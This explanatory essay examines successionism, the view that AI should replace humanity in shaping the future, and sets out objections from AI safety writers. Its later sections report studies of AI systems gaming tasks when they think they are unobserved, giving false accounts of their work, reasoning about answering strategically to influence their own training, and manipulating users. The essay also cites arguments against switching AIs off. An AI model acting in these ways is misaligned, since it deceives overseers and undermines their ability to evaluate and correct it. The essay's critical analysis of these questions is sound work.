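# Why some AI safety writers reject the idea of a "worthy successor" to humanity

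## What a worthy successor is meant to be, and who objects

A worthy successor is a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that humans should want it, rather than themselves, to determine the future. The term comes from Daniel Faggella, who runs the AI market research firm Emerj and hosts a podcast on the subject. The intelligence he has in mind is an AI. His ideal is part of successionism, the wider view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity in determining the future. L Rudolf L, a blogger who opposes successionism, credits the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch with naming it.

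The question has become practical because several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches humans across the range of mental tasks. Many people in the field expect AGI to lead to superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every such task. Most of the companies say they want these systems to respect human values. Successionists tend to think this aim is mistaken, because they believe it would hold back an AI that could become morally superior to humans.

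Some of the most detailed replies come from AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing catastrophic harm. The main authors are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Jan Kulveit, Nina Panickssery and L Rudolf L. All of them take the possibility of replacement seriously and want to prevent it. They disagree about why it should be prevented and whether a good enough successor would make it acceptable.

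### Faggella's case

Sutner, in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, quotes Faggella's written definition of a worthy successor as having more "capability, intelligence, ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value" than all of humanity. Faggella apparently treats moral value as a consequence of the other three, since he puts "subsequently" before it. He wants to see the growth of what he calls potentia, a word he takes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, who used it for a thing's power to act and to go on existing.

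Faggella's argument appeals to experience as well as power. In *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, Koetsier reports his reasoning that humans experience far more richness than the amino acids and early cells they descend from, and that there is presumably as much richness again above the human level. Faggella concludes that anyone who is glad life climbed this far should hope it climbs further. He calls this further climb "ascension" and regards it as the great moral good. He is extrapolating from a single line of descent, though it is hard to see why the human level should be the top.

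He used a metaphor to make the same point to a New York audience in 2025, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). He described consciousness, the capacity for experience and moral value, as a flame that may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. Humanity is the torch that carries it at present, but it may not be the best torch. If AI could carry the flame much further, and feel kinds of bliss that no human can imagine, he saw no reason to refuse. The metaphor separates what is worth keeping from whoever carries it, and much of the later disagreement is about whether that separation makes sense.

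For Faggella, a worthy successor must also be conscious. An AI that outdid humans at everything but felt nothing would not qualify. His most eminent sympathiser, the cosmologist and former Royal Society president Martin Rees, appears in an episode whose title makes this condition explicit: we should step aside if the machines are conscious. According to Faggella's summary of the interview, *Martin Rees*, Rees would consider the loss of the human species a smaller tragedy than a wasted chance to seed a more diverse and potent future.

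Besides making a moral case, Faggella predicts that humanity will "attenuate", or fade out, not long after AGI arrives, and he doubts that people will have much say in it. He finds the idea of merging with the machines lovely but unrealistic. He told Koetsier that nobody lets goldfinches set policy on criminal law or sewers, and he does not see what his own intelligence would add to a world of planet-sized computers. At best, he hopes that human minds will be uploaded, as an act of charity, into a "sugar cube" of computing hardware. There they would live through a trillion years of bliss in perhaps six hours of Earth time, until the greater intelligence found a more productive use for the hardware.

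A person can accept the forecast and reject the moral claim. Yudkowsky and Soares's position is roughly that humans are on course to lose the future and that this would be the worst thing that could happen. Faggella's own wording is also conditional. If humanity must bow out, and he suspects it must, he would like the exit to be a good one.

He sorts opinion about AI's future on a grid. One axis is the destination, which can be preservation (build nothing beyond the human), progression (powerful tools with humans still at the core) or ascension. The other is the route, which can be strict control, international collaboration or full openness. He favors ascension through collaboration, but would be content to stay at progression for a while first. He told Koetsier that a worthy successor will not come automatically from running the first thing that resembles strong AI on enough chips, and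 he wants coordination to avoid an arms race. He therefore disagrees with effective accelerationism, a movement dating from 2022 whose founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, urges the fastest possible development of advanced AI even if it harms humanity.

### How widely people hold the view

Faggella organised an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Vox reports that staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, along with people from think tanks that shape US government policy on AI. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him brave and said Carson was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

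Over drinks afterwards, the guests said they wanted rather different things. Some were transhumanists, who hope to keep a version of humanity going through life extension, enhancement and eventually uploading minds. Others wanted descendants that leave humanity behind altogether. A biologist proposed that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then direct its own evolution, and accepted that only a select group of people would survive. A researcher from one of the major AI companies went further and said it was all right if no humans survived, because AIs have learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

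This shows that one researcher holds a startling view and that people close to the technology thought the subject worth their time. People could attend without agreeing, as Carson did. Faggella's estimate of the room was a host's quip, and Vox could name only the keynote speakers, so the lab employees' remarks do not commit their employers to anything. Vox nonetheless judges that the view is no longer fringe. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, thinks that few people hold it but that they occupy "stations of great influence". L Rudolf L also thinks they are few, and that their influence is growing among the people who affect AI development most. These are impressions from people who move in the same circles, and none includes a count.

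One of the best-known statements of the idea came from Richard Sutton, who helped to found reinforcement learning, the technique of training a system by reward, and won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2025. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares quote him imagining the worst case, in which AIs refuse to cooperate, take over and kill everyone. "Is it so bad?" he asks. He argues that humans succeeded earlier forms of life, and he finds it arrogant to suppose that the human form should last for ever. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which reposts part of an October 2025 press essay, reports that he compares AIs to children and says no parent would want a button for switching off a child who did the wrong thing. He also said that he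 sees nothing sacred in human DNA.

Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, reached a similar position earlier. In 2015 he argued with Elon Musk about whether digital minds should be free to take over. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a speciesist. Philosophers of animal ethics use that word, modelled on "racist", for someone who gives extra moral weight to their own species without good reason. The physicist Max Tegmark remembers Page saying at Musk's birthday party that year that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. These accounts of Page's views are second-hand. People who object to succession still face the charge of speciesism, and they have to decide whether to deny it or to accept it and ask what is wrong with favouring humans.

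### Control and experience

L Rudolf L distinguishes two meanings of "replacement". In control succession, AI systems steer the future, though humans may still exist. In experiential succession, no humans or other living things remain, and the experiences that give the world its value are those of AI systems.

L Rudolf L's mildest example of control succession is a change in government, in which an AI that nobody can bribe might gather citizens' preferences and settle policy in place of a president or prime minister. He finds some arrangements of this sort entirely reasonable, though he suspects that a human should at least double-check the grand strategy. He opposes the stronger idea that humans should not judge or choose at all, and that AI systems should run the world, and individual lives, of their own volition. His example of experiential succession is a universe that contains AIs and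 no organic life, an outcome the lab researcher on the hotel balcony was content with. A successionist holds that such a universe would be worth something and perhaps be better than any human future.

In Faggella's sugar cube scenario, humans have lost control of everything but have wonderful experiences while the simulation runs. When the greater intelligence reclaims the hardware, those experiences end, and the only ones left are its own, if it has any.

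In 2026 the research organisation Forethought published a sober argument for handing the future to AIs that pursue the good. It gave three replies to the worry that the result would be alien to human values. The future will probably fall well short of its potential anyway, so a handoff only has to be better than the alternative. Values will also change a lot over thousands of years, whoever is in charge. And on many philosophical views, what is objectively good is whatever people would want after ideal reflection, so the outcome might be less alien than it seems. The argument assumes AIs that do pursue the good, and whether anyone can build them is a separate question.

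### Where the objectors divide

One way to sort the objectors is to ask who would still object if successionists were right that the AI would be conscious, live a rich life, and build a varied and kind civilisation.

Most of Yudkowsky and Soares's case would not apply to a splendid successor. They reject the charge of speciesism and describe their values as cosmopolitan, meaning that they welcome the flourishing of minds very unlike our own, including minds that run on transistors and want nothing that humans want. They think humanity should build superintelligence someday, and they consider a civilisation stuck forever with twenty-first-century values dystopian. They object to the present path, on which they expect superintelligence to kill everyone and then make very little that even a cosmopolitan could value. That expectation rests on Yudkowsky's thesis, known as the fragility of value,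 that losing even one essential human value could leave the future almost worthless. They would stop development and spend a long time learning how to do it properly. They would still object to a splendid successor if creating it meant killing everybody who stood in the way, which they regard as the conduct of a supervillain. The good future they describe has humans or their descendants living alongside strange new civilisations.

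Kulveit, an AI safety researcher best known in this debate for his account of how belief in a worthy successor spreads, leaves open whether humanity should ever hand over to AI. He wants a wiser humanity to decide. His position allows for an eventual handover, but not for letting a few companies bring one about in the meantime.

Panickssery would object even to a successor that was everything Faggella hopes for, because she thinks worth alone would not entitle it to replace us. L Rudolf L holds a similar view. He sees the core of successionism as the belief that moral value is abstract and not tied to a particular kind of ape, and he thinks that belief is wrong. He argues that people may defend themselves and their descendants even if someone has "proved" that something else would be more optimal. But he does not conclude that AIs can never matter, and he warns that mistreating AIs that might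 be sentient could also be a tragedy.

### What a successionist has to show

A successionist needs four claims to get from admiring a possible AI to advising humanity to make way for the one being built.

1. A worthy successor is possible. Something non-human could matter morally as much as humanity does, or on Faggella's definition more. Ordinary moral language leaves little room for "more". The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, points out that his colleagues speak of humans as having "full moral status", as if the gauge stopped there, and he sketches three ways in which some future being might go past the mark.

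2. What gets built would probably be a worthy successor. Yudkowsky and Soares direct most of their fire at this claim. Faggella does not make it about the current race. He needs something weaker, that patient and coordinated work could produce one, but then his advice gives no support to handing over to whatever arrives first.

3. People could tell a worthy successor from an unworthy one. They would have to do so before the handover, because a superintelligence in charge of the world might not give it back. The more a successionist relies on waiting for the right AI, as Faggella does, the more depends on being able to recognise it.

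4. Having recognised it, people should step aside. This does not follow from the other three, and even someone who accepts them can stop short of it. Forethought raises the possibility of a bargain in which present-day values govern the region of space around us, while AIs devote the distant remainder to producing as much value as they can.

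## Why most successors would create little of value

The main argument against expecting a worthy successor from the current race goes back to Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009). He holds that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals steering it come, in detail, from human morals and from the standards by which people revise those morals. He admits that the essay mostly delivers a conclusion. The full defence, by his own estimate, takes up three-quarters of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. Put as premises, it runs roughly like this:

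1. Human value has several parts, and more than one of them is essential. Take away an essential part and the future is worth next to nothing, however much of the rest survives.
2. These parts are accidents of human evolution. Our ancestors acquired certain wants because those wants helped them reproduce, and people now pursue the same things for their own sake. Instrumental values (wanted as a means to something else) turned into terminal ones (wanted for themselves). A mind with another history has no particular reason to end up with the same list.
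3. A powerful optimiser, meaning a system that is very good at steering the world towards its goals, makes what its goals contain. It makes anything else only when that is useful to it.
4. Once such a system controls the future, nothing outside it will put back what its goals leave out.

Yudkowsky does not think that every omission would be fatal, only that several different ones would.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another part of their book's online supplement, that a superintelligence would not correct goals that seem stupid to us, though many people first assume it would. They imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It can foresee that if it rewired itself to want happiness, it would be happy and would never want to change back. It declines because there would then be fewer cubes, and in doing so it makes no error that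 more intelligence could fix. A person would likewise refuse a pill that made them care only about cubes, even knowing that their later self would be grateful.

### Three minds with one thing missing

Yudkowsky illustrates the first premise with three imagined minds, each of which has nearly everything humans care about.

The first successor lacks boredom. It finds a single superb experience and replays it forever, across as much of space as it can reach. The second lacks the idea that feelings should refer to something real. It feels as though it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. It has become what philosophers call an experience machine, a device that supplies any experience its user wants. The third places no value on subjective experience. It makes real discoveries, but no conscious being is there to enjoy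 them.

The third case should persuade many more people than the first two. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure matters, could see a very good future in the first two. But Faggella disqualifies any successor that feels nothing, so he already accepts that one omission can ruin everything, and the third case should persuade him too. Yudkowsky is least sure of this case, however. He says he does not quite know that such a mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him, and there is no agreed test for it.

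The premise treats values as factors to multiply, not items to add, so losing one essential value would remove all of the future's worth and not just that value's share. Suppose, using invented numbers that are not Yudkowsky's, that each essential value has a 0.9 chance of surviving in the successor's goals, independently of the others. With three such values, the chance that all survive is 0.9³, or about 0.73. With ten, it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If value merely added up, the future would keep 90% of its worth on average in both cases. The low figure for ten values also depends on independence. An AI that learned all ten from the same source would tend to keep or lose them together, and the chance of keeping them all could then be as high as 0.9.

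Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) contains a more pessimistic model of the same kind. It scores a future between 0 and 1 on five independent factors and multiplies the scores. The average score on a factor is 0.5, but the expected value of the future is only about 0.03. That value is relative to the best future humanity could achieve, so a world with a low score could still be wonderful to live in. Yudkowsky has a bleaker outcome in mind, a future so dull that nobody would mourn its loss.

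### Why a love of strange minds does not help

Yudkowsky expected people to call this view provincial. He replies that he would be delighted by a galaxy full of beings who look nothing like humans and pursue pleasures he cannot share. But he argues that the wish for such a galaxy is itself a value that some humans happen to hold, and that a wonderful future will come about only if somebody wants it and works for it. Faggella's hope for ever richer experience is also such a value, and an AI will share it only if its training happens to instil it.

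In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares turn this into an argument from their cosmopolitan values. They argue that most possible minds do not share those values, and that a superintelligence without them would probably seize resources and leave no room for any other civilisation in its region of space. They call this a "cosmic paradox of tolerance", because anyone who wants a varied future cannot hand it to a mind that will make everything the same. They can imagine a later civilisation choosing, with safeguards, to create some creatures who care nothing for variety or sentience, but they object to giving such a creature absolute power. They also refuse to choose between permanent human supremacy and a blind race to superintelligence, since stopping is a third option.

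In 2023, Soares wrote a parable for people who would settle for an AI with rich and complicated goals. An engineer doubts that the AI will be monomaniacal. A colleague points out that humans would seem monomaniacal to a mind that wanted titanium cubes, because they would fill galaxy after galaxy with happy people and never spare one for cubes. The engineer replies that the AI's values still won't be simple, and that complexity is good. The program they are training then becomes superintelligent. It burns every human and young alien civilisations around other stars for fuel, and fills the galaxies with puppet shows in which vaguely human-shaped figures perform dances that satisfy some drive left over from training. The shows are complex in the technical sense, since no two of the figures' utterances are alike, but they have no audience, and the AI itself never felt anything.

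The parable counters the view that complexity can stand in for value. It also describes a successor that inherits something from humans, but not the part that mattered. It gives no reason to think this outcome is likely, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to rely on the premises to show that.

In an appendix to *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Kulveit accuses successionists of a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a strong claim but retreating to a more easily defended one when challenged. The easily defended claim is that some form of succession might happen one day and might even be desirable. Successionists need the stronger claim that the succession people are likely to get, if nobody prevents it, is good, but evidence for the weaker claim is not evidence for this one.

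This criticism fits some advocates of a successor better than others. When Sutton asked "Is it so bad?", he was talking about the worst case, so he was defending the bolder claim. Faggella does not expect a worthy successor to come automatically, and he mostly keeps to the more modest claim, which is easier to defend.

### Exploration and boredom

One of the oldest objections to *Value is Fragile* concerns its first example, boredom. Critics argue that any agent with a difficult goal has to explore, because an agent that keeps repeating one method will miss better ones. They conclude that almost any capable mind will develop something like boredom without anyone building it in.

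In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky agrees that such agents explore but denies that this amounts to boredom. He considers a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. At first it would put a lot of resources into researching how to harvest stars and make paperclips. As the research yielded less, it would spend less time thinking and more time manufacturing, always using the best method it knew. Humans, by contrast, want to keep learning new things even when doing so serves no further purpose.

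*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* gives the example of a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake but cannot calculate the best recipe in advance. Given a billion galaxies, it might spend a million years and one galaxy trying every plausible cheesecake, never the same one twice. Once the improvements became negligible, it would turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that forever. It would have explored as much as a good strategy requires, yet all but a billionth of its universe would be identical.

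That answer seems sufficient for an agent with a fixed goal and no rivals, but less clearly so for the AIs that people actually train. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language models might come to want some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. They add that an AI with a curiosity drive might well replace that drive with a more efficient calculation. But their own titanium-cube example implies that an AI that truly valued curiosity would refuse to give it up. Their prediction therefore holds only if the AI has the drive without endorsing it.

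A second group of critics appeals to evolution and competition. They argue that a mind competing with rivals in a changing world must keep learning, so competition should preserve something like boredom. Natural selection also seems likely to produce pleasure and pain again. If intelligent octopuses inherited the Earth, many people would value that future much more than a heap of paperclips.

Yudkowsky partly agrees. He lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities, and writes that people might want to be friends with aliens who had independently evolved just those three. His 2009 wording therefore looks too strong, since a future could have some value without inheriting anything from humans if its makers developed similar values on their own. Competition among AIs would not necessarily produce such values. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher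 Joe Carlsmith imagines AIs that fight and trade with each other, some maximising staples and others thumb-tacks. He accepts that this might be better than a world of only paperclips, but questions how much better.

### What AIs take from human writing

Today's AIs learn from an enormous quantity of human text, which gives them a connection with humanity that no alien would have. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), written shortly before he took a job at the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith argues that because a language model learns the concepts of helpfulness and honesty near the start of its training, they are more likely to shape its motivations. It could still understand them without caring about them. Natural selection, by contrast, could not have made early humans want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of genetic fitness. Carlsmith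 also complains that pessimists treat bizarre AI behaviour as evidence but learn nothing from good behaviour.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If AIs are trained on human data* that such training makes human concepts more likely to matter to an AI, but that this barely helps. They compare it to asking monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet*, with the typos corrected, instead of all of Shakespeare. The odds are astronomically better, but whoever asks will still be disappointed. They expect an AI's drives to be, at best, tenuously related to kindness or friendship. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* they grant that the idea of free people getting what they want appears in the training text, but they doubt that an AI will adopt preferences just because the text mentions them. The monkey comparison seems unfair, since monkeys type at random and developers reward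 models for behaving well, but there is still disagreement over how much that improves the odds.

In *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026), researchers prompted language models to hold particular values, then gave them a standard psychological questionnaire. In humans, values form a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Every model's answers reproduced this circle and correlated highly with human data. Because the values came from the prompts, this is good evidence that models know how human values fit together, but weak evidence that they hold those values.

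*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the gap between models' moral choices and people's. Increasing the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) tenfold narrowed the gap by only about 21%. At that rate, halving the gap would require a model roughly a thousand times larger.

AI systems can also inherit human values unevenly. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second AI that scores its answers as a stand-in for human judgement. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian et al., 2026) found that reward models built on Llama leaned towards "agency" and those built on Gemma towards "communion", two broad dimensions psychologists use to describe people. The difference remained even when the researchers gave both the same preference data and further training, and they traced it to the underlying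 language models. Values therefore seem to pass from the first stage of training into later systems and to be hard to correct. Although both leanings are recognisably human, which is somewhat reassuring, nobody chose to give them to the models.

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and other institutions, found that models' preferences were coherent enough to count as value systems, and that in some cases the models valued themselves above humans. Most such research asks models what they would prefer, but *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made twenty leading models carry out the tasks they chose. All twenty had similar preferences, and the more capable models had stronger and more consistent ones. This is evidence against the idea that each new AI's values are a random draw from a vast space of possible minds. But the shared values may not be good, and preferences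 among questions and office tasks reveal little about what a system would do if it controlled a galaxy.

None of these experiments tests the situation that worries Yudkowsky, in which a system far beyond human ability pursues its goals as hard as it can and nobody can stop it. Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares largely because he thinks developers can avoid that situation. He wants AIs that follow instructions and refuse to go rogue, and he thinks their motives could be rather alien without causing disaster. But he accepts the fragility argument, at least for the purposes of his essay, for an AI that humans trust to optimise the whole future without correction, and he concludes that current techniques are not fit to build one. A successor in Faggella's sense is that kind of AI, so Carlsmith's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares gives successionists almost no support.

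### Whether humans would pass the same test

If small differences in values ruin the future, other people's values might ruin it too. Carlsmith raises this in *An even deeper atheism*, where he looks for a general argument behind the three imagined minds. The closest he finds is "extremal Goodhart", a version of the rule that a measure stops working once people aim at it. Two slightly different sets of values mostly agree in ordinary life, so what scores well on one usually scores well on the other. A superintelligence searches a far larger range of possibilities, where that agreement breaks down. If it follows one set, the arrangement of the universe it likes best may be no better, by the other set, than one picked at random.

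That argument applies to humans as well as machines. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with life in an experience machine, and by Yudkowsky's standard they would empty the future of value. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, have much in common with negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering. Yet given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would aim to fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would aim for a universe with nothing in it. Yudkowsky's side could answer that humans would converge with enough reflection, but Carlsmith calls that a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

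Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would do far better than a paperclip maximiser, and that much of the horror comes from imagining any single agent as dictator of the universe. People with different values already live together, partly because none of them has that much power. If humans can survive these differences, the general argument does not show that every difference in values is disastrous, and an AI whose values were about as close to ours as a stranger's might be survivable too. Carlsmith quotes the researcher Katja Grace, who says human faces could equally be called fragile, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Yet image generators produce convincing faces and rarely leave out the nose. Yudkowsky's three examples are all large omissions, and training may produce quite different errors.

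Deliberate design can produce things that would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that hardly any of the ways to shape metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. The fragility of value is therefore a much stronger argument against accepting whatever AI happens to come first as a successor than against accepting one that people had carefully designed over a long period, assuming they knew how.

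Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, comes to a similar view without relying on the thesis. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) he describes two possible futures. In one, AIs with recognisable hopes and dreams live peacefully alongside humans for a while, then settle the galaxy with a few cyborgs. They remember humanity fondly, argue about politics and make art, though no human could understand it. In the other, an unconscious paperclip maximiser kills everyone and destroys all record of them to reuse the atoms. He expects something in between, which he could call "catastrophic" or "basically fine" depending on the details.

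He cares whether the AIs are conscious, whether they exist as separate individuals, and whether they have art, philosophy and curiosity beyond what their goals require. He doubts that merging with the machines would resolve the question. In chess, teams of a grandmaster and a program beat programs alone for about ten years after Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov, but then the human stopped adding anything. Even if the AIs had all these qualities, he would resist a forcible takeover, as he would resist an advanced alien fleet that came to kill humanity for the Earth's resources. He says the AIs he would willingly cede the future to "won't appear by default", and argues that making one would take the same work as learning to trust it with a decision about humanity's fate.

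## Whether people could recognise a worthy successor, and would owe it the future

Even if patient, coordinated work could produce a worthy successor, as Faggella hopes, somebody would still have to judge whether a finished AI was one. People would have to say what makes a successor worthy, check that the AI has those qualities, and check that it will keep them once nobody can correct it.

### Saying what worth consists in

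L Rudolf L tests claims about what makes the world valuable by defining the proposed quality and then imagining as much of it as possible. He often hears people in the tech industry say that value is complexity, since brains, societies and nearly everything else people care about are complicated. But one standard measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that would produce a thing, and random noise scores highest on it. Entropy, roughly disorder, peaks when everything has dispersed into a cloud of gas. Negentropy, its opposite, peaks when everything sits motionless at absolute zero. "Intelligence" seems to do better, but he suspects this is only because nobody can define it mathematically.

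He makes a similar complaint about potentia, the power that Faggella wants to see grow. He thinks that every familiar word for the ultimate good has some silly implication, and that Faggella gets around this by using an unfamiliar one.

One reader replied that potentia means life growing more complex in a way that respects the individuality of humans, rather than a quantity to maximise. The reader does not attribute this reading to Faggella. On this reading, the useful question is what sort of process should shape the future, for instance how widely it should spread power and how much curiosity it should allow. This version survives L Rudolf L's test, but it builds respect for individual humans into the ideal, which is hard to reconcile with Faggella's sugar cube, where uploaded minds last only until something greater wants the hardware. It also makes a successor harder to judge, because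 people would have to argue about the process instead of measuring a quantity.

L Rudolf L also tells a parable in which a stranger offers to replace a forest with plastic plants and drones that have more of whatever a visitor likes about it. The visitor can name many of these things, such as the smell, the insects and the rustling leaves, but can never be sure that the list is complete. Some readers thought the parable was unfair to the other side. One described a forest that really would be better, with climbable trees the size of redwoods, walkways between them, peaches and walnuts to eat, and bears that never attacked anyone. People can see the appeal of such a forest without a formula for what makes forests good.

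People might recognise a better mind in the same way. The same reader imagines someone who has come to know a compassionate, poetic AI and would rather have it as a descendant than have children. L Rudolf L's test does not apply to this person, who is not maximising anything. But a visitor can inspect the new forest and still keep the old ones. Someone who knows and loves an AI, and for that reason wants it to inherit the world, has to be sure that the character they know will be the one in charge.

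### Checking that an AI has it

An AI might persuade people that it is a worthy successor even if it isn't. In the appendix to *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. His example is ChatGPT 4o, an OpenAI chatbot that he assumes nobody would want running the future. Yet some of its personas persuaded people to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights. He adds that AIs will only get better at manipulation.

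Kulveit warns that if a model can win people over without any moral insight, then its success in doing so is weak evidence of insight, and will be weaker still as models become more persuasive. One critic objected that the faults of a weak model do not show that a stronger, better-engineered one will share them. That is true, but Kulveit's warning does not depend on the stronger model sharing those faults.

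An AI's conversation can mislead people even without manipulation. Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, argues that the part of an AI that chats with users does not seem to control the part that writes code or prose. He compares it to Schulenburg, the German ambassador to Moscow in 1941, who passed on friendly assurances and probably believed them until a few hours before Germany invaded. An AI's kindness in conversation could likewise be sincere but a poor guide to what the whole system will do. This is a hypothesis about current systems, based largely on Yudkowsky's own use of two models, and later systems may be better integrated.

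Consciousness, which Faggella requires of a worthy successor, is harder still to check. Asking the AI does not settle the question, because its answer is subject to pressures that Kulveit describes in both directions. In unmoderated settings, personas that claim to be conscious tend to spread, since they trigger people's protective instincts, but developers often instruct their models to deny being conscious. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Anthropic's welfare assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which includes automated interviews with the model. Interviews record how a model describes itself, but training shaped those descriptions, and they would read the same whether or not the model felt anything.

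Judges could go by what an AI does rather than what it says, but this works only if it behaves the same way when it thinks nobody is testing it. In November 2026 Anthropic reported on audits of Mythos 5.2 in which an investigator used tools for reading the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, the model's awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or whether for the better.

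In a small outside experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, on a task that offered an obvious way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single task, so it shows that the effect can occur but not how common it is.

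Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most of the other tasks in peralice's benchmark. The few apparent exceptions looked at first like grading errors, because the model's account of its work seemed innocent. A closer look showed that the account was false, because its numbers differed from those in the model's code. A judge who hadn't checked further would have concluded that the model was remarkably honest.

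### Checking that it will keep it

An AI with good values would also have to keep them, and its good intentions can make it harder to check whether it has. Models sometimes reason about how training will change them, and *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) discusses cases in which they seem to do so from good motives. In one, Fable 5.2 knew that the published answer to a problem was wrong but considered giving it anyway so that training would not make it less honest.

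This is reassuring about the model's motives, if the reasoning is sincere, but it does not help the people examining the model, because an AI that adjusts its answers to protect good values looks much the same from outside as one protecting bad values. People also cannot directly test how an AI behaves when nobody can correct it, because they can still correct it during the test. They could try to fool it into believing that it was already in charge, but models are getting better at noticing artificial situations.

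### Whether worth creates a duty to step aside

Even if people could know that an AI was worthy, Panickssery would refuse to make way for it. Successionists often ask her why value should depend on biological humans, and she agrees that defining value that way would be hard to justify. Her objection rests on a preference for her own kind. She prefers her relatives to strangers with similar qualities, and would never agree to sterilise or kill them so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She thinks most people feel the same way about having descendants. In her view, they can therefore cooperate to keep humanity going without first proving to a neutral judge that humanity deserves it, just as parents can support each other's right to put their own children first.

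She accepts very gradual change to humanity, in which each generation comes from the last and endorses the next, as happened when apes evolved into humans. She contrasts this with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and virtuous, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She would also see some sense in building a worthy successor if human extinction were almost inevitable, but she thinks the risk from AI is low, a view far from Yudkowsky's.

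L Rudolf L calls his own version of this view territoriality. He holds that people need no further justification for their goals, are entitled to defend their share of the universe, and need not apologise for the fact that something else could use their carbon atoms.

Critics reply that a preference can be natural and still be bad. People have often used loyalty to their own group to excuse conquest and discrimination. One critic of Panickssery says he has an equally innate desire to hurt anyone who opposes him, which he works hard to suppress. A defender answered that such urges undermine a person's other aims, whereas love of one's own kind need not. The critic was not convinced, because he also wants joy and variety in minds of every sort, and a strong preference for humans could interfere with that.

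The family comparison also suggests reasonable limits to the preference for humanity. Parents may refuse to trade their child for a better one, but that doesn't entitle them to enslave the neighbours' children for its benefit. Declining to build a successor harms no existing being. But if large numbers of conscious AIs already existed, keeping them subordinate so that humans stayed in charge would look much more like the old wrongs, and Panickssery's argument would not justify it.

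Another objection is that anyone can claim territoriality. If people need no neutral justification for pursuing their goals, the staff of an AI company could pursue theirs and build the successor, and the AI could then claim the whole universe as its territory. L Rudolf L speaks of a person's own slice of the universe, which suggests that a company goes well beyond its slice when it risks everybody's life. But the critic points out that AIs might also gain control gradually, through trades and delegations that violate nobody's property rights. Territoriality gives people a reason to resist a conquest, but it protects them much less against a long series of transactions that each seemed harmless.

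Some people do not share this attachment. One reader feels no closer to the humans of ten thousand years from now than to a civilisation of AIs, and expects neither to have values much like his own. Panickssery would have to answer by appealing to the generations that connect us to those distant humans, each of which she values for its own sake. On this view, who counts as "us" depends more on how a change happens than on how similar the end result is. She even says that if a computer could faithfully simulate her family and all their descendants at enormous speed, she might accept the descendants it produced.

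Kulveit's objections do not depend on a preference for humans. He says most people want their children to inherit the future, so a succession would mainly have to come about through force or trickery, and neither would make it right. He also denies that people alive today have the right to choose extinction for everyone who might come after them. And because nobody yet understands consciousness or value well, replacing humanity could permanently destroy things whose importance nobody had noticed. The argument from consent would weaken if most people came to favour a handover, provided the AI had not talked them into it, but a bad handover would still be permanent.

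### The case for handing over

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* is a guest post for Forethought by Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a pseudonymous blogger who was then a visiting scholar there. The blogger argues that AIs could outdo people in virtue, intelligence and speed. Developers can aim to make AIs good, whereas evolution did not aim to make humans good. The blogger would choose AIs that think carefully about ethics and change their values when the arguments warrant it.

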